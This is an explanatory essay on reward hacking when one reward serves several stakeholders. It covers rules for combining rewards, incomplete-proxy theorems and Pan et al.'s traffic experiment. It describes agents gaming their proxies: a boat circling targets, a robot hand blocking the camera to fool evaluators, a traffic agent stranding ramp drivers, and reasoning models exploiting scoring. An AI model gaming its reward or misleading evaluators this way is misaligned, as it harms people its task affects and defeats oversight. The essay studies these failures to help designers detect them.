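# Reward hacking when one reward must serve several stakeholders: why proxies are gamed and how designers detect it

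## Rewards, proxies and stakeholders

In reinforcement learning, software called an agent learns from a numerical score called the reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game or a road network, and receives reward for what it does there. Its policy is the rule that sets which action it takes in each situation, or the odds of taking each one. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm shifts the policy towards the behaviour that earned more total reward. Because luck affects the total, researchers judge a policy by its average total reward. If the reward leaves out something the designers care about, training does nothing to protect it.

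The true reward is what the designers want, counting everyone they mean to serve. They can rarely measure all of it, so they train the agent on a measurable substitute, the proxy reward. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives examples from current AI systems: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) stands in for working code. Designers use proxies because they often rise and fall with the true reward. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy reward raises it while the true reward falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define a proxy as open to hacking if one policy earns more proxy reward but less true reward than another, since training may then move the agent from the better policy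 to the worse one. They also prove that proxies wholly safe from this are very rare.

In the best-known example, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. Players score by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress round the course, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the racing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

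Here the score was the proxy reward and performance in the race was the true reward. The base policy is the standard of comparison, which can be either the policy before optimisation or, as here, the ordinary behaviour of human players. Anyone who watched only the score would have concluded that the agent had learned to race well. A record of finishing positions would have corrected this mistake, because finishing position was not used in training. A held-out measure is a measure of outcomes that designers keep out of training so that they can check the measures used in it.

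Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term "specification gaming" for much the same behaviour, and compare it to a student copying another's homework to get the right answers without learning the material. Researchers collect such cases in public lists. *Specification gaming examples in AI* combines several older lists, Krakovna and colleagues had around 60 examples in 2020, and *Your AIs don't do what you want*, a 2026 forum post, gives its own unchecked count of more than three thousand. The behaviour has also spread well beyond games. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) cites many publicised examples since late 2024 of reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer, exploiting the wording or scoring of their tasks. Economists had observed long before that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. This is the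 usual wording of Goodhart's law, named after a remark that Charles Goodhart made about British monetary policy in 1975.

### From one number to several

A stakeholder is a person or group whose interests the agent's actions affect, whether or not the reward includes those interests. The boat race has hardly any stakeholders, but many problems have several. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses a dammed lake to show why this is difficult. The dam's operator decides how much water to hold back. Farmers downstream need water stored through winter and spring and released in the irrigation season. People on the shore want the lake's level to stay within a certain range, so that it does not flood and they can use it for recreation. Storing more water for the farmers increases the risk of flooding on the shore.

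An agent that ran the gates could receive a separate number, called a reward component, for each of these interests. The list of component scores is the reward profile. Standard training algorithms maximise a single number, so somebody has to turn the profile into a combined reward. Hayes and colleagues describe the usual process. An engineer assigns a large penalty to a flood, a positive reward to power output and a negative reward to every time step in which irrigation demand goes unmet. The engineer then trains the agent, looks at what it does and adjusts the numbers, repeating this until the behaviour seems acceptable.

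They object that this leaves the engineer to make trade-offs that belong to someone else, in this case a government. The engineer also has to guess at the weights, because the relation between weights and outcomes may not be linear, so doubling the weight on power need not double the power. They also object that a single number makes the resulting behaviour hard to explain. Suppose a household robot smashes a vase, and its designers want to know why it did not swerve. From a combined value, they would learn only that swerving would have scored, say, 3.451 lower. From separate components, they would learn that swerving would have removed almost all risk to the vase but raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5 per cent. The designers could then discuss whether the robot had overestimated that risk, or whether saving the vase was worth slightly inconveniencing the dog.

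The reinforcement learning researchers Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton accept that an agent may have multiple objectives, but hold that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of them. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) replies that an agent with a list of rewards can optimise any measure of overall benefit, including measures that are not weighted combinations. Whether the agent needs the list therefore depends largely on whether a weighted combination is good enough.

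### Three rules for combining

*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2022) studies a setting in which each of *n* stakeholders has a separate reward function. *V*₁ is the total reward that the first stakeholder can expect under a policy, *V*₂ is the total for the second, and so on. The weighted sum multiplies each of these values by a fixed weight and adds the results. The worst-off rule takes the smallest value. The product rule multiplies the values together, which economists call Nash social welfare. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Tian and Peng, 2022) uses the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product, which ranks any two sets of values in the same order as the product does.

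Take three stakeholders and two policies. The first policy gives everyone 8. The second gives two of them 12 and the third 1.

| Reward profile | Sum, equal weights | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 8, 8) | 24 | 8 | 512 |
| (12, 12, 1) | 25 | 1 | 144 |

The second policy scores higher than the first only under the sum. If an agent starts at the first profile and trains on the sum, moving to the second raises the combined reward by one point, while the third stakeholder loses seven of its eight points. This is a collapse, in which one stakeholder's outcome, or one component, falls far below its starting level while the combined reward rises.

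The rules differ in how much the other two stakeholders must gain to outweigh that loss. Under the sum, they need to gain only a little over 3.5 points each. Under the product, each would have to rise from 8 to about 22.6, and if the third stakeholder's outcome fell to zero, no gain elsewhere would be enough, because the product would be zero too. Under the minimum, no gain is ever enough. Giving the third stakeholder more weight in the sum protects them only up to a point. In this example, any weight above 8/7 of the others' reverses the result, but whatever the weight, a large enough gain for the other two will reverse it back. Some rules fall in between, such as the generalised Gini rule, which sorts the outcomes and gives the lowest the most weight. With equal weights it becomes the plain sum, as *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026)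 notes, and with all the weight on the lowest outcome it becomes the minimum.

The minimum is a flawed rule because it gives (12, 12, 8) and (8, 8, 8) the same score, although the first is better for two people and worse for nobody. Mandal and Gan treat this as a failure of Pareto optimality, the first of four conditions that they think any fair rule should meet. Another condition requires, in effect, that the ranking of two policies depend only on the ratio between what each stakeholder gets under one and under the other. Suppose that the designers record the third stakeholder's outcomes in a unit a tenth of the size, so that (8, 8, 8) becomes (8, 8, 80) and (12, 12, 1) becomes (12, 12, 10). The sums are now 96 and 34, and the minimums 8 and 10, so both rules reverse their earlier order even though nobody is better or worse off. The products are now 5,120 and 1,440, which leaves their order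 unchanged. The two remaining conditions are that swapping the stakeholders' labels makes no difference (anonymity), and a technical requirement of continuity. Mandal and Gan prove that, if every situation offers at least four possible actions, only the product and rules that always rank policies exactly as it does meet all four conditions.

Designers still mostly use the weighted sum, largely because it is convenient. Once the weights are fixed, there is a single reward, and standard algorithms can solve the problem, as *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. The minimum and the product need their own methods because they break the step-by-step addition of rewards on which those algorithms rely. For the product, Fan and colleagues show that even approximating the best expected Nash welfare is computationally intractable, including in problems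 small enough for the algorithm to keep every situation in a table. Their learning method is a workable approximation that beats weighted sums on Nash welfare in their experiments, but it takes a designer more work than choosing three weights.

### One person's criteria, several people's interests

The same arithmetic applies to a single person with several wishes. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a traveller who weighs time, cost, comfort and reliability in choosing between a car and the subway. The car may be faster and more comfortable, but it costs more. If she pays extra to arrive sooner, both the loss and the gain are hers, and nobody else has grounds to complain. At the reservoir, the gain and the loss fall on different people, because the shore resident is flooded when the farmer gets the water.

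Technical work often treats several people and one person's several criteria as the same case. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, defines a welfare function as one that combines the utilities of all "users (or objectives)". The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the argument for a particular rule may not be. Anonymity, which requires a rule to treat all the utilities alike, is reasonable when they belong to different people. It is an odd requirement for criteria, because the traveller may care more about time than about comfort, and a rule that treats them alike serves her badly. For example, (12, 12, 1) might be a fast, cheap and rather uncomfortable trip that she would happily take.

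Recommender systems, which suggest products or videos, show both situations. Burke and Abdollahpouri (2017) observe in *Patterns of Multistakeholder Recommendation* that most recommender research on multiple objectives concerns only the end user, for example by weighing the accuracy of suggestions against their diversity. They contrast this with a few systems that serve separate parties, such as one at LinkedIn that combined the perspectives of recruiters and users. A single user's criteria can also conflict, as when a person likes food that harms their long-term health. A collapsed component is therefore a warning in either situation, but it shows that a stakeholder has lost out only if the component had tracked that stakeholder's interests.

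### Four faults in a reward

Replacing the sum with the minimum or the product deals with one fault, where the designers have measured every party correctly but adding the results hides one party's loss. A reward that serves several parties can go wrong in three other ways, which no rule for combining the results can fix.

A reward may measure a stakeholder's interests badly. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face while the agent was not touching the block. Picking up the block and placing it was hard, so the agent flipped it upside down, which put the bottom face on top. The measurement was accurate, but height was the wrong thing to measure. The boat race has the same fault. In the three-party example, a measure that recorded the third stakeholder's 1 as a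 9 would turn the second profile into (12, 12, 9), which beats (8, 8, 8) under every rule.

Sometimes evaluators judge the right thing but see only part of what happened. Krakovna and colleagues also report on a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the evaluator, who could not tell from that view whether the hand was holding the object. In systems of this kind, designers train a reward model, which learns from human judgements to predict which outputs people prefer, and then use it as the proxy reward. Training a policy against such a model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

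The remaining fault is leaving a party out of the reward. Skalse and colleagues illustrate it with a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, a robot that cleans the attic scores higher than one that cleans the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two. Leaving out only the kitchen is harmless in this example, because no plan that scores higher on the two counted rooms is worse for the owner. The rooms are one owner's criteria, but a reward can omit people in the same way. Burke and Abdollahpouri call a recommender system "neutral" towards a party when it makes no attempt to serve that party's interests, and one of their examples is an online shop that ignores its suppliers when it recommends goods. Without the third stakeholder, the two profiles become (8, 8) and (12, 12), and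 the second policy scores higher by the sum (24 against 16), the minimum (12 against 8) and the product (144 against 64).

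## Why a reward that leaves someone out does more harm the harder it is optimised

A reward that leaves out a stakeholder hurts them when the agent can earn more by taking something from them, and the harm grows as the agent gets better at this. Without that incentive, the omission may be harmless. For example, a robot that earns nothing for the kitchen may leave it as it was. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation mathematically and identifies the conditions under which optimising an incomplete reward for long enough always ends badly.

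### A world where attributes compete

The model contains a human, who cares about *L* attributes of the world, and a robot, which can change the world. A state is a list of *L* numbers, one for each attribute. The human's utility serves as the true reward and rises whenever any attribute rises. Each attribute has a minimum value.

A constraint creates trade-offs between the attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write it as *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *s* is the state and *C* increases with every attribute. While *C*(*s*) is below zero, the robot can raise one attribute without changing the others. Once *C*(*s*) reaches zero, raising one attribute requires lowering another.

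The human cannot write down everything that matters, so the proxy reward depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes (*J* < *L*). The robot moves gradually away from the initial state. The only assumptions about its behaviour are that it respects the constraint and eventually maximises the proxy.

They illustrate this with a recommender system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers reward revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimises this reward, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes are rewarded.

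If the robot settles in some state, every unrewarded attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Suppose one were still above that value. Lowering it slightly would free some room under the constraint, which the robot could use to raise a rewarded attribute. That would increase the proxy, so the robot would not have settled yet. How much this matters to the human depends on how bad those lowest values are.

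### Three parties and twelve units

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model one human with many wishes and leave combining several people's preferences to future work. The same mathematics still applies if each attribute is one stakeholder's share of something and utility is whatever the designers mean by serving everyone.

Suppose three parties share 12 units of a resource and each must keep at least 0.01. True utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of their shares, which ranks splits exactly as the product rule does. Logarithms make an extra unit worth less to a party that already has many: going from 1 unit to 2 is worth as much as going from 5 to 10. The proxy adds up the logarithms for only the first two parties.

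| Split | Proxy reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2), the start | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| (5, 5, 2) | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| (5.995, 5.995, 0.01) | 3.58 | −1.02 |
| (4, 4, 4), the best split | 2.77 | 4.16 |

Six units are unused at the start. The agent gives them to the two parties it earns reward for, which brings the allocation to (5, 5, 2). The third party has lost nothing, so the proxy and true utility have both risen by 1.83, and anyone comparing the two increases at this point would find no difference.

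With the slack gone, the agent can gain only by taking from the third party, and it does so until that party is at the floor. The proxy rises by a further 0.36, while utility falls by nearly five.

The damage comes very late in the optimisation. At (5, 5, 2), a small transfer lowers the third party's utility by 0.5 per unit and raises the others' by 0.2. When the third party is down to 0.1, the same transfer lowers its utility by 10 per unit and raises the others' by about 0.17. Overall utility drops below its starting value only when the third share is down to about 0.23, and by then the proxy has made 98 per cent of its total gain. Utility falls by another three points during the last 2 per cent.

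An agent could also take from the third party before using up the slack, since both moves raise the proxy, and the problem would then show sooner. The model's result holds whatever the order, because it concerns only where the agent ends up.

### When the loss has no limit

With a floor of 0.01, the example ends at a utility of −1.02. With a floor of 0.0001 it would end at −5.63, and with a floor of one millionth at −10.23. Utility can fall without limit as the floor is lowered. For any level of utility, however low, the robot will end up at or below it if the floor on an unrewarded attribute is low enough, whichever attributes the proxy includes and however it weighs them.

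Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when, for any given level, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. The theorem therefore requires both compactness and a low floor, and an incomplete reward can be harmless when either is missing.

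If a floor guaranteed every party at least one unit, the agent would end at (5.5, 5.5, 1), with a utility of 3.41. That is worse than stopping at (5, 5, 2), but still much better than the start.

Compactness fails if true utility is the sum of the shares. Moving a unit from the third party to the first then leaves utility unchanged, so without a floor on the shares the agent could keep doing it indefinitely. The split (5.995, 5.995, 0.01) adds up to 12, twice the starting total, so the agent has succeeded by the designers' own standard. The theorem therefore gives the third party no protection if the designers do not care how the total is divided. This problem comes from the rule for combining the shares, and it would remain even if the proxy included everyone.

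Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as, roughly, how much the human currently cares about it relative to how much of the constraint it uses up. In the example, a party's sensitivity is 1 divided by its share. Suppose that utility and the constraint are both sums over attributes, and that raising an attribute always uses up at least some minimum amount of the constraint. Compactness then holds if each attribute's sensitivity never increases as the attribute grows and eventually falls to zero. Diminishing returns produce this pattern, and so does each extra unit using up more of the constraint than the last. Since most people value a tenth unit less than a first, the condition seems likely to hold in many real cases, though the result is a theorem about a simple model, not a forecast.

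### Protecting the rest and updating the reward

One of their two remedies makes the reward depend on the full state. The robot must keep every unrewarded attribute at its starting value while it improves the others. The proxy is the true utility with those attributes fixed, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. In the example, the robot would reach (5, 5, 2) and stop.

This is hard to arrange, as they acknowledge, because the attributes left out of the reward are presumably numerous and unknown. Designers who forgot the third party when they wrote the reward will probably forget it again when they list what the agent must not disturb.

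The other remedy is for the human to look at the state of the world at regular intervals and either switch the robot off or give it a new proxy. This does not help if the robot might wreck an unrewarded attribute for a tiny gain in a rewarded one, because the human's only safe choice is then to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an unrewarded attribute only when this helps to raise a rewarded one. If the proxy consists of the *J* attributes with the highest sensitivity, utility is certain to rise for a while. The human has to replace the proxy before the order of sensitivities changes, so the robot must not change the world faster than the human can respond. It must also not interfere with the updates.

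Using both remedies together leads to the best possible state. In each round, the human rewards only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot keeps the others fixed. At (5, 5, 2), the third party has a sensitivity of 1/2 and the other two have 1/5. The human rewards the first and third parties, and the robot splits their seven units evenly, which gives (3.5, 5, 3.5) and a utility of 4.11. Rewarding the first and second parties next gives (4.25, 4.25, 3.5) and a utility of 4.15. Further rounds approach (4, 4, 4).

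Each proxy in this sequence includes at most two parties, yet all three end up with the best split. The incomplete rewards are tolerable here only because the human knows, at each round, every party's share and how much it matters, including for any party the proxy leaves out.

### How far to optimise

A cruder remedy is to stop optimising early. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents with a fixed reward that depends on outcomes. Their baseline is a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's goals, such as an untrained neural network. Such a policy is useless but mostly harmless. They ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent for its reward to be safe.

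Marklund and colleagues' lower bound multiplies roughly the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome by the number of safe outcomes the designer must describe, because any particular one may turn out to be unattainable. As an illustration, they suggest that an agent maintaining a company's software might need terabytes for a single outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes. The main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other, which is plainly untrue of human preferences. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and they argue that the total would still be prohibitive. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work.

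Goldilocks' Law is the more useful result. However little information the designer can supply, optimising some proxy by a limited amount beats the uninformed baseline, provided that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. In practice, developers limit optimisation by keeping the policy close to a base policy or by ending training early. In the twelve-unit example, the right stopping point is (5, 5, 2). The law shows that a good stopping point exists but not how to find it. The proxy can't be used to find it, because it keeps rising smoothly past its value there, 3.22. Only a held-out measure of the third party's share would show when further optimisation starts to do harm.

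### Why almost every proxy can be hacked

Skalse and colleagues ask when harm is possible and need no assumption about diminishing returns, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask when harm is certain. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward unhackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the two never rank a pair of those policies in opposite orders. An unhackable proxy may still score two policies equally when one is truly better.

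This requirement is extremely strict. For each situation and action, a policy has a visit count, which is the expected number of times it takes that action in that situation, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected total reward is the sum of each visit count times the reward for that action in that situation, so it is linear in the visit counts. Each policy is a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward function defines a direction in that space, with policies further along it scoring higher.

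If policies can choose actions at random with any probabilities, the points that represent them fill a solid region. For example, if the proxy rewards distance north on a map and the true reward is distance north-east, a small step west-north-west from any point inside the region raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Some such step exists whenever the two directions differ. The only exceptions are when the two rewards rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same score. Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds if one considers only policies within a fixed margin of the best, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

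In their cleaning robot example, leaving the kitchen out of the reward was harmless when the robot either cleaned a room or did not, but it can mislead when the robot can clean a room with some probability. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times in ten scores 0.9 on the proxy but is worth 1.9 to the owner, so the proxy favours the policy that is worse for the owner.

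If the set of policies is finite, as it is when the agent can never randomise, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking, provided that the policies do not all have identical visit counts. Because a finite set of policies has gaps between its visit counts, one can turn the true reward's direction slightly until two policies tie, and stop before they change places. The choice of proxies is still limited. For example, an environment with two situations and two actions has four policies without randomness. A proxy can treat two of them as equal, but making any three equal makes all four equal.

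These results show that once the agent can randomise, no reward that leaves out something of value is safe by design alone, but they do not show that hacking will happen. The definition counts pairs of policies that training might never produce. For example, a dishwashing robot that happens to solve climate change would score badly on the dishes but very well on the true reward. A later definition is less strict and starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the base policy. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to limit the policies available to the agent, limit the amount of optimisation, or use methods that do not optimise a reward.

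### Paying for the task that can be measured

Economists found the same problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the tested skills. Similarly, factory workers paid a fixed amount per item may produce more items of lower quality, or neglect the machines.

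In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer has a noisy measure of some tasks and perhaps none of others, and pays a fixed wage plus an amount that depends on the measures. In the main version, how burdensome the work is depends only on total effort, so higher pay for one task draws effort away from the rest. The best contract can be a fixed wage alone, even when the employer can measure some output well. More generally, the harder it is to measure the tasks that compete for a worker's attention, the weaker the case for paying by results on the task that is easy to measure.

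*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield with applying this way of thinking to AI in 2019, by treating a reward model as an incomplete contract. The comparison is good, but it fails for the fixed wage. A teacher on a fixed salary still teaches, but the equivalent for an agent is a constant reward, one of the trivial cases that nobody can hack, and it gives the agent nothing to learn from. Two of the economists' other suggestions apply better to AI. Employers can restrict what workers do outside the measured task, much as the protected attributes restrict the robot. They can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong incentives for the measured tasks do not draw effort away from the rest.

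Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the employment model to AI training. An agent divides limited effort among many dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. They prove that the agent puts no more effort into any uncovered dimension than the best allocation would, and usually less, so the overall result is worse than the best one. This is a much milder conclusion than that the overall result falls without limit. In the twelve-unit example, (5, 5, 2) counts as a distortion because it falls short of (4, 4, 4), even though everyone is at least as well off as at the start.

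Their model is milder partly because the agent gives some weight to the designers' real aims as well as to its evaluation. The alignment gap, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives its behaviour instead. If we apply this idea to the twelve units with a gap of 0.9, the third party counts for a tenth as much as each of the others. The agent then chooses roughly (5.71, 5.71, 0.57), with a utility of 2.93, which is still above the start. A small amount of concern for the omitted party prevents the worst outcome, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the agent has none.

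Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows when agents use tools, because each pair of tools that interact adds something new to check. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and 100 tools create at least 5,050. Designers who add one check per tool would then cover at most 18 per cent of the dimensions with 10 tools and 2 per cent with 100. The counting is sound if one accepts the assumption. Their further claim that harm must grow as coverage shrinks is less secure, because it relies on their main proposition, which proves that some distortion exists but not that it increases with the number of unchecked dimensions.

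### Can one number stand for everyone?

Some people would object that the fault lies in a badly chosen reward, and that a single number could represent all the parties properly. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 supports this view. It applies when each person's preferences over uncertain outcomes obey the standard axioms of expected utility. If society's preferences obey those axioms too, and society is indifferent whenever every person is, then society's preferences must follow a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

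One can dispute Harsanyi's premises. Suppose two people want an indivisible prize. A sum with equal weights assigns the same value to tossing a coin for it as to giving it to the first person outright. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that the coin toss is fairer. The product of the two people's expected utilities is also higher for the coin toss, at 0.25, than for the outright gift, at 0. Anyone who prefers the product for this reason, as Mandal and Gan's conditions would require, must reject Harsanyi's premise that society's preferences obey the axioms.

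*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar position by a different argument. It proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as perception and learning, can all be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* notes that Silver and colleagues treat multi-objective methods as solutions for special cases. But their hypothesis is about where abilities come from. Even if it is entirely correct, a designer could still write a reward that leaves out a third of the people affected, and a very capable agent would then pursue the wrong goal.

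In their incomplete-proxy theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that a single utility function captures everything the human wants. The twelve-unit example also has such a function, the sum of three logarithms. The third party lost its share because the agent trained on only two of the three terms. Harsanyi's theorem, if one accepts it, guarantees that the right sum exists, but it does not supply the weights or the measurements needed to compute it.

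The weights are hard to choose because a sum depends on the units of each person's utility, so somebody must decide how one person's gain compares with another's. How accurate the weights need to be varies. Skalse and colleagues find that giving a cleaning robot equal rewards for all three rooms is safe if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, provided the robot's plans involve no randomness. If the last room is worth 3, equal rewards rank cleaning the other two rooms above cleaning that one alone, although the two are worth only 2.5 together.

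The harm also depends on the form of the reward. When the reward uses logarithms, giving the third party a tenth of its proper weight leads to the same tolerable split as before, with a utility of 2.93. When the reward is a plain weighted sum of shares, a weight of 0.99 against 1 is enough to reduce the third party's share to the minimum, because each unit adds slightly more to the reward if it goes to someone else.

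A reward can mismeasure what people want even when it includes everyone. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) examines rewards that give credit for a step towards something people want as well as for the thing itself. Reward models can easily acquire this fault. For example, someone who dislikes vegetables may choose them over ice cream to be healthy, but a model trained on that choice may reward eating vegetables as if it were the goal.

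In an example from Marklund and colleagues, a waiting state has a reward of 0, an intermediate state has a reward of −1, and a goal has a large reward, say 20. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the waiting state and usually stays there for a long time. If the wait averages 100 steps, repeating the whole cycle earns about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the proxy gives the intermediate state a reward of 1, a twentieth of the goal's value. On the proxy, the agent can earn 1 per step by staying in the intermediate state, but only about 0.21 by repeating the cycle. It therefore never goes on to the goal, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average. They expect the same sensitivity to errors in the proxy wherever people can reach what they want only occasionally, while an undesirable step towards it is always available.

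## A traffic controller that keeps cars off the highway

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a robot that eventually finds the best way to exploit its reward. Real agents vary in ability, and a weak one may never discover the exploit. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of increasing ability on the same flawed rewards and measured how the true reward changed. In one experiment, the more capable agents raised the average speed on a road by leaving some drivers stuck.

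### The merging experiment

The experiment simulates traffic in which cars on a ramp have to join a highway that already carries many more cars. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which drivers go as fast as they can but tend to slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The agent controls the acceleration of the rest. It observes only the position and speed of its own cars and of the cars immediately ahead of and behind each one.

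The true reward is higher when the average commute is shorter and the cars accelerate less. The proxy reward replaces commute time with average speed, which seems harmless because a faster car arrives sooner.

The policy is a neural network, and Pan and colleagues varied its size. Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the cars already on the highway. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp, so the people in it never arrived. The highway drivers no longer had to brake for merging cars, and because they greatly outnumbered the drivers on the ramp, the average speed rose.

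Suppose there are always 20 cars on the road, 18 on the highway and 2 on the ramp, and a new car replaces each one that finishes its three-kilometre journey.

| | Ramp cars merge | Ramp cars stop |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of highway cars | 15 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Speed of ramp cars | 15 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed | 15 m/s | 18 m/s |
| Highway journey | 200 seconds | 150 seconds |
| Ramp journey | 200 seconds | never ends |

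An hour's wait on the ramp adds an hour to the two drivers' journeys, but the average speed is still 18. A stationary car counts as zero in the average however long it waits, so its journey time can grow indefinitely without lowering the average.

Stopping raises the average speed only because the ramp drivers are a minority. With 15 cars on the highway and 5 on the ramp, the average would be 15 either way, and the agent would gain nothing. The proxy counts ramp drivers as much as anyone else, but they lose out because speed is a poor measure of a long wait and because averaging lets other drivers' gains offset their loss. Commute time could fail them too if the designers averaged it over completed journeys only. In the example, that average would fall from 200 seconds to 150 because it would leave out the stranded drivers.

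### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues built nine proxies across four simulated settings: traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They sorted the proxies into three types. A proxy with the wrong weights includes everything that matters but gives some of it too much or too little importance. A proxy with the wrong concept measures something different from what the designers care about, such as speed instead of commute time. A proxy with the wrong scope measures the right thing in too few places or over too short a time. For example, a city that can afford to monitor only its highways may push congestion onto local streets, where it doesn't measure the delays.

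For each proxy, they increased the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting.

| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Did larger networks lower the true reward? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed in place of commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
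| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Weights | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Insulin | Uses health risk in place of cost | Concept | Yes | No |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |

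Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward as the networks grew. In four of those, the true reward fell suddenly at a certain size, when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call these changes phase transitions. They make it risky to predict how large agents will behave from tests on small ones. In the merging task, every test below the threshold would have shown a car that merged. Pan and colleagues therefore also released a task in which a detector must spot the misbehaving policies without access to the true reward.

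Wrong weights did harm in one of four cases, and a wrong concept in three of four. The result for weights fits the cleaning robot of Skalse and colleagues, which tolerated moderate errors in the value of each room. But the researchers designed all nine proxies themselves, so these proportions are weak evidence of how often real rewards fail.

### Political cost, insulin and a pacifist pilot

The pandemic simulator models infections in a population based on Austin, Texas. Each day the agent sees test results, which reveal only some infections, and decides whether to tighten, loosen or keep the current restrictions. The true reward balances public health, the economy and political cost, and the proxy omits political cost. The larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one, while few people were in intensive care. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of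 restrictions low, so the policy did very well on health and the economy. Pan and colleagues count it as a failure because the public may resist strict rules when it sees little sign of disease.

That verdict depends on how much political cost matters. Someone who cared mainly about health and jobs might well prefer the larger network's policy. The simulation treats health, jobs and political cost as three criteria for one government, so a fall in the true reward does not show which citizens are worse off.

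In the insulin task, the agent sets a dose every five minutes from the previous four hours of glucose readings and doses. The proxy measures the patient's health risk. The true reward is the expected cost of treatment, for a patient who cannot afford the safest plan. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. Health and money are both the patient's own concerns, and another patient could reasonably choose the expensive plan.

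One Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive and penalised it for shooting, although the true reward was the game's score and shooting enemies earns points. This flaw did no damage because skilful flying raised both rewards. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, so they could survive without flying.

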